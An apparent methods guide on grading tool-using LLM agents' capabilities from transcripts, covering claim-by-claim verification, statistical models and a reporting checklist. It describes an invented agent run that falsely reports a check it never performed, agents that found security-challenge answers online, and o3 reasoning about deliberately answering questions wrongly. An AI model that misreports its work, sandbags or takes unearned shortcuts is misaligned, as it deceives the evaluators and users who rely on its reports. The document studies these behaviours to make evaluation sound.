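*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) addresses a similar problem by marking a run as fabricated if the final answer asserts a result from a tool but the logs show no tool output. Run C would pass if the evaluator applied this rule to the whole run, because the run contains plenty of tool output. The evaluator has to apply the rule to each claim separately.

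Before concluding that the check never happened, the evaluator should rule out an incomplete record. Training might have continued in the background after the time limit, or a sub-agent might have finished it. A new model file in the folder would suggest that one of these happened. Suppose there is no such file, and all the sub-agent logs are complete.

The evaluator can then run the missing check by retraining the model on the agent's final folder with the same settings and measuring the accuracy. Suppose the result is 81%. The repair works and the reported figure is right, but the agent confirmed neither. The agent gets credit for M4 but not for M5, and the evaluator records that its report contains a false statement. If the claim being tested is that a research group can rely on the agent's reports without checking them, the false statement is evidence against that claim even though the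 number is correct.

Software can do some of this work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extracts the claims from a finished run, turns them into tests, runs the tests and stores the evidence with the verdict. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its verdicts matched the official results more closely than those of the best judge-model method its developers tried. In one case, the benchmark had passed a program that violated a condition stated in the task, and the system saved a runnable example of the failure. Language models still extract the claims and review the evidence, so people should check a sample for missed claims.

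None of this explains why the agent in Run C reported a check it had not made. It may have misread the message about the time limit, or it may have written what a finished report usually contains. If the reason matters, the evaluator can restart the run 20 times from just before the report, and another 20 times with the message changed to "Training failed. No model was saved." Suppose the agent claims a completed rerun in 14 of the first set and 3 of the second. The clearer message would then have prevented most of the false claims, which suggests that misreading usually caused them. The remaining three would need another explanation, and the evaluator still could not be certain which explanation applied to the original run.

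## Combining process and outcome into a graded capability claim

Suppose an evaluator has coded 60 runs of one agent on the data-leak task and checked the codes against the logs. Each row of the resulting table lists one run's milestones, its quality codes and whether it passed. The pass rate of 40% uses only the last column. To use the rest, the evaluator first has to find out how the codes relate to passing.

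### How often a code goes with a pass

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with how common each code is in passed and in failed runs. The following counts are invented and are for "early test", the code for an early check that could rule out a likely cause.

| | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early test | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| No early test | 8 | 24 | 25% |

The code appears in 67% of the passed runs and 33% of the failed ones. This comparison can expose a problem. If a code for mistakes is more common in passed runs, its definition may be poor. And if nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it did little to inflate the pass rate.

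The next step is a *risk ratio*, which divides the pass rate with the code by the pass rate without it:

```
risk ratio = (16/28) / (8/32) = 0.57 / 0.25 = 2.3
```

Runs with an early test passed 2.3 times as often as runs without one (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 4.5), but telling the agent to test early would not necessarily double its pass rate. Suppose that in 12 of the 32 runs without an early test, the agent spent all its steps installing software, as in Run A, so it could neither test a cause nor pass. Excluding those runs, 8 of the remaining 20 passed, and the ratio falls to 1.4 (0.8 to 2.7), which is compatible with no link between early testing and passing.

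Task difficulty can also create a link. Here are invented counts from two versions of the task. One version has exact copies of the test images in the training folder, and the other has cropped copies, which are harder to find.

| Version | Passed with an early test | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Cropped copies | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
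| Both together | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The early test makes no difference to the pass rate in either version. The combined risk ratio is still 2.1 because the agent tests early more often in the easy version, where it also passes more often.

Run length, which raises the count of any code, is harder to deal with because its relationship with failure depends on which runs are compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by coding agents. Failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but the relationship often reversed when the analysis compared different agents on the same task. The evaluator can reduce the problem by coding a fixed stretch of every run, such as the first ten turns after M2.

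Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. For this code, the evaluator could pick a random half of the runs, tell the agent in those runs to test a cause before editing anything, and then compare the pass rates of the two halves.

### Placing agents and milestones on one scale

A risk ratio deals with one code and one outcome at a time. The *partial credit model* uses all the milestones and several agents at once. It comes from educational testing, where Geoff Masters introduced it in *A rasch model for partial credit scoring* (1982). The usual formula, which also appears in Winsteps' *Partial Credit model*, a help page for statistical software, is:

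```
log( P(score j) / P(score j − 1) ) = ability − difficulty of step j
```

In the invented task, the score would be the furthest milestone a run reached. The agent's ability and the task's step difficulties are on the same scale. If ability equals the difficulty of the step to milestone j, a run is as likely to end at milestone j as at the one before. If ability is one unit higher than that difficulty, the run is about 2.7 times as likely to end at milestone j as at the one before.

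In the partial credit model, the "difficulty of step j" depends partly on how hard the next step is, so it can't be read as the difficulty of step j alone. *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* (Verhelst and Verstralen, 2008) shows this with a hypothetical problem. Students add two numbers, divide the result and then take a third step, which is a square root in one version and a very hard integral in the other. The division is the same in both. In the square-root version, many students who get through the division can also take the square root, so few finish with exactly two steps. The division's estimated difficulty is therefore about 1.1 units higher in that version.

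The same thing happens with agent A, the invented agent that attempted the data-leak task 20 times. It reproduced the discrepancy (M2) in 18 runs and found the cause (M3) in nine of those. Six of those nine went further, so three runs ended at M3 and nine ended at M2. The partial credit model compares these two counts, which makes M3 look hard. If the repair became impossible, all nine runs that found the cause would end at M3, and finding the cause would look easier even though the agent was no better at it.

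Verhelst and Verstralen describe a *sequential model* that suits ordered steps better. It considers only the runs that reached a milestone and asks whether they reached the next one:

```
log( P(reaches the next milestone) / P(stops here) )
    = ability − difficulty of the next milestone
```

For agent A, nine runs went from M2 to M3 and nine stopped at M2, so the left side is log(9/9), or 0, which means the agent's ability equals the difficulty of finding this leak.

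Both models assume that one ability covers every step. This assumption fits agents A and B badly because agent A's lead came from the first two milestones, and a single ability estimate would imply that it was also better at diagnosis. Estimating engineering and diagnosis abilities separately would be more accurate but would need more data.

Either model needs several agents that attempt the same tasks, because with one agent on one task we can estimate only the difference between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The milestones also have to come in order, so neither model fits a run that jumps from M1 to M6 by guessing. Agent A reached M1 in all 20 runs, so its estimated log odds for that step are infinite. With only five long runs, the estimates for many other steps would also be infinite.

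Estimating a single effect for all steps requires less data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this in a trial with people. For each task, it modelled the furthest step each participant completed and estimated how much access to a language model changed the odds of getting further. An evaluator could compare two agents the same way if one agent's advantage is roughly equal at every step.

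### Pooling runs within tasks and agents

A *hierarchical model* deals with small samples by letting tasks and agents inform each other's estimates. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, offer a set of such models and software for fitting them. In simplified form:

```
passes on a task     ~ Binomial(number of runs, p)
log( p / (1 − p) )   = agent effect + task effect
agent effects        ~ Normal(average agent, spread between agents)
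task effects         ~ Normal(average task, spread between tasks)
```

In the first line, each run passes with probability p, and in the second, p depends on the agent and the task. The last two lines treat the agents and tasks as members of groups, so estimates based on little data move towards their group's average.

Suppose an agent passes 40% of runs on most tasks, and tasks are similar enough for that average to count as much as ten runs. If the agent passes all three runs on a new task, the estimate is (4 + 3) / (10 + 3), or 54%. If it passes all 30 of 30 runs, the estimate is 85%. (This is a simpler calculation than the full model uses, but the effect is the same.)

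The evaluator can use "reached M3" as the outcome instead of a pass, or add "early test" to the second line to estimate its link with passing while holding the agent and task constant.

Luettgau and colleagues tested their approach on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general-purpose agents. They ran four models about ten times per task, at up to four levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either passed or failed every attempt. The binomial model above predicts fewer of these extreme results. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution, fitted the data better. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also found that it fitted much better on a mathematics test and an agent benchmark.

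HiBayES is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but pooling worked in the GAIA analysis because there were many tasks, with 11,650 observations in total. Three runs on each of two tasks provide almost no information about how much tasks differ, so the result depends mainly on the *prior*, the range of values that the evaluator considered plausible beforehand. The evaluator should fit the model with several priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

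One rule in HiBayES treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies completely inside the other's. I would not use this rule with so little data, because an agent with three runs has such a wide interval that it would count as equivalent to many agents with more runs. It is better to estimate the difference directly and decide in advance how small it must be not to matter.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimate of the effect of reasoning effort changed a quarter as much with the amount of data as the estimate from a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups of results. This is encouraging, but a prior makes estimates more stable even when the prior is wrong.

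Evaluators who don't want to choose priors can use the method in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). It draws a random sample of tasks, then a random sample of runs within each task, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Resampling only the runs would make the result look too certain. But with only three tasks, the method can't show how a fourth would have changed the result.

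### Deciding what the tasks need to show

A model can fit perfectly and still say nothing about the claim. *Evidence-centred design*, a method for building educational tests, connects the two. Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, describe assessment as reasoning from a few things that students say, do or make to what they know or can do more broadly. The designer has to make each part of that reasoning explicit:

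| Part | Question | Answer for the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Student model (the claim) | What are we measuring? | Whether the agent can find and repair data leaks in published machine-learning code |
| Evidence model | How do we measure it? | The coding rules for M3 to M5, and a rule for combining the codes across runs |
| Task model | Where do we measure it? | Several papers with different kinds of leak, and some with no leak |

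*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) stresses that designers do this before they write any questions or collect any data. *ECBD* (2024), an adaptation for language-model benchmarks, distinguishes scoring one item from combining the scores of many. It also addresses whether the items will provide enough evidence.

The invented task alone is too narrow to support the claim. It contains only one kind of leak, and the evaluator can't use it to tell an agent that diagnoses leaks from one that blames a leak for every gap in accuracy. The evaluator also needs tasks in which the gap has another cause, such as fresh images that really are harder.

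In the data-analysis tasks in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents answered most questions correctly before they opened any files. The paper therefore reruns the agents with the evidence withdrawn or reversed. An agent that keeps its answer after the evidence is reversed probably did not use the evidence the first time.

### A graded scale for the data-leak claim

The scale below is an illustration with arbitrary thresholds. Evaluators could justify other thresholds, but they should fix them before scoring the runs.

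| Grade | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0. No relevant progress | At least 20 runs across two tasks, none past M1, and a person has ruled out faults in the environment |
| 1. Reproduces the problem | M2 in at least a quarter of the runs |
| 2. Finds the cause | M3 for at least two kinds of leak, each through a check that could have ruled the leak out |
| 3. Completes with stated help | M6 in at least half of the runs with help, and a full description of the help |
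| 4. Completes sometimes | At least one pass without help on each of two tasks, which a person has confirmed as earned |
| 5. Completes reliably | A lower confidence limit of at least 80% for the pass rate, across five tasks that include gaps with no leak, and no false statements in the reports |

An agent whose results don't fit any grade gets "not determined" rather than grade 0, since grade 0 is also a claim that needs evidence.

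The grades are not strictly ordered, because what grade 3 shows depends on the help the agent received. If the help was a working installation, the agent still found the leak by itself. If the help was a hint to compare the two folders, the agent may never have found a leak unaided. The grade therefore has to be accompanied by a description of the help.

For grade 5, an agent would have to pass 14 out of 14 runs, or 21 out of 22, to bring the one-sided 95% lower limit on its pass rate to 80%. These counts assume that the runs are independent and have the same pass rate. Runs on a few different tasks do not meet those assumptions, so the evaluator should use one of the methods above to set the limit. Run C would rule out grade 5 because the agent reported a check it had not made, even though the run passed.

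Agents A and B would both get grade 1, because each attempted only one task. The grade doesn't show how they differ, so the evaluator should also publish the counts. A fair statement for agent A would be: "In 20 unaided runs on one task, the agent reproduced the discrepancy 18 times, found the leak in nine of those runs and passed once. The leak consisted of exact copies." This is more useful than the grade alone, and it doesn't imply that the agent can find other leaks.

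### What failures and missing behaviours show

Reading a transcript can overturn an individual result. It may show that a success was unearned, as when agents in cases collected by Kirgis and colleagues found the answers to security challenges in online blogs. It may also show that a failure did not reflect a lack of ability. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another case, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty.

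A spurious failure is poor evidence that the agent lacks the capability, but evaluators should not count it as a pass, because the agent might have failed even without the fault. They should repeat the run, or exclude it and report the exclusion.

A behaviour's absence is much weaker evidence than its presence. An agent may not check for altered copies because it has already found exact ones, or because it has run out of steps. It may also miss something by chance. An agent that finds the leak in 20% of its runs will miss it in all of five runs about a third of the time. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports an agent that failed 4 of 15 tasks when it tried each once. When it tried each task 15 times, it solved two of those four at least ten times.

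A claim that an agent can't do a task needs more runs, a generous budget, and attempts to help the agent with better tools or instructions. If the agent still makes no progress, the evaluator can say that it failed under those conditions. This is a stronger claim than "we did not see the capability", though the agent might still succeed with better tools.

### Inferring capability from the demands of a task

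Evaluators can also estimate capabilities without reading transcripts. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts the next jump better than knowing that they cleared 85% of past jumps at unknown heights.

One group of researchers defines 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory. A judge model rates how much of each capability a benchmark question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level few people have). A statistical model then estimates the level at which an AI system starts to fail. The researchers checked the method on simulated agents and profiled six AI systems. They also asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most in their work.

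*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar profile of ten cognitive faculties. Each score is the share of a sample of adults that the system outperforms. The framework deliberately covers what a system can do, not how it does it.

A profile can help predict performance on tasks that nobody has run, which a milestone count for one task can't do by itself. It also avoids the work of coding long transcripts. But the employees in Prunty and colleagues' study rated how important each capability was, not the level required, so the result suggests which jobs are promising but not whether the system is good enough to do them. Burnell and colleagues say that such profiles do not replace tests of the actual work.

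A profile also has the same faults as the scores it uses. If an agent finds an answer key, its score will still count as evidence of reasoning. For the invented task, rated demands may be most useful for choosing new tasks. The evaluator could vary how much code the agent has to keep track of and see at what point the agent stops reaching M3.

### Do process scores predict later results?

Process scores tend to be higher in runs that pass. In *ClawTrack* (2026), process quality had a correlation of 0.466 with success, which leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. One agent got a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before finding the answer by chance. *AgentLens* (2026) compares runs with known good ones and suggests that roughly half of failed runs follow a reasonable strategy but make a local error.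 But a process score is worth collecting only if it predicts something that the evaluator doesn't already know from the outcome.

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents received code with an unfixed bug and had to write a test that would detect it. They could see whether their test failed on the faulty code, but not whether it would pass once the bug was fixed. The researchers checked this with the hidden fix, repeated the check, and also checked whether the test still failed after an unrelated change. Only 208 of 1,255 runs (16.6%) met all the conditions.

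Judge models rated the transcripts without seeing the hidden result. The researchers then measured how much adding these ratings improved a prediction based on the visible outcome and the cost of the run. They measured the improvement in *AUC*, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Judge | Added to outcome and cost | 95% interval |
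|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.014 | −0.011 to 0.050 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | −0.006 to 0.065 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.050 | 0.013 to 0.095 |

Only the largest of the five judges clearly improved the prediction. Its contribution fell to 0.020 (−0.001 to 0.048) when the prediction also used eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran tests. Evaluators should therefore try such counts before paying for a judge.

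Telling the largest judge the visible outcome raised its standalone AUC by 0.103. When a judge knows the outcome, its process score partly repeats that outcome, which is another reason to hide outcomes from coders.

All the judges and agents were small open models, so a current frontier model might add much more. The hidden result also concerned the same piece of work, not a later task.

Researchers have also tried to predict the result of a run before it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that much of the apparent success of these predictions comes from recognizing hard tasks. In their example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two rates, and no information from the runs themselves, gets an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

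On larger datasets, such a predictor reached up to 0.945. Real monitors using the early part of a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, though prediction improved later in the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly found that a model's uncertainty midway through a run is a weak predictor of eventual failure, because agents often change direction.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports more positive results on tasks not used for training. On the customer service benchmark Tau2-Bench, its method stopped 45% of runs early, saving 20% of the steps, and predicted the results of those runs with 84% accuracy. These figures combine different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could explain part of the accuracy.

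Evaluators most need to know whether process scores on one set of tasks improve predictions of an agent's pass rate on other tasks. There is little direct evidence on this. A good test would score many agents on one set of tasks, predict their results on another with and without the process scores, and check the predictions on agents from a new model family. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026), which uses six process measures to make benchmarking cheaper, reserves all agents built on Qwen models for testing in this way. Until such tests succeed more widely, a process score describes how an agent handled the tasks it attempted, and its value for predicting performance on other tasks is an assumption.

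### A reporting checklist

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines existing advice on reporting AI evaluations. Its review did not cover agent testing, but the paper says most of the advice should apply there too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) adds that, for agents, passing a task should require the capability being tested, and the grader's mark should match real success. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results item by item so that others can examine what a score means.

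For a graded claim based on transcripts, the report should include:

1. The exact claim, with the model, scaffold, budget and any help that the agent received.
2. How the evaluator chose the tasks, what they vary, and what the instructions give away.
3. The coding scheme, weights and grade thresholds, and when the evaluator fixed them.
4. The number of runs per task, and every excluded run with the reason.
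5. The pass rate and milestone counts for each task, with intervals that allow for differences between tasks.
6. Who or what applied each code, what they knew about the outcome, and how well they agreed.
7. The judge model's error rates and any correction for them.
8. How many passes and failures a person read, how many were unearned or spurious, and how these affected the score.
9. For any link between a code and success, the counts behind it and what the analysis held constant.
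10. The formula and priors of any statistical model, and whether other reasonable choices change the grade.
11. Which codes depend on the agent's written reasoning, and how the evaluator checked it.
12. A table with one row per run, and the transcripts or a way for outside reviewers to see them.
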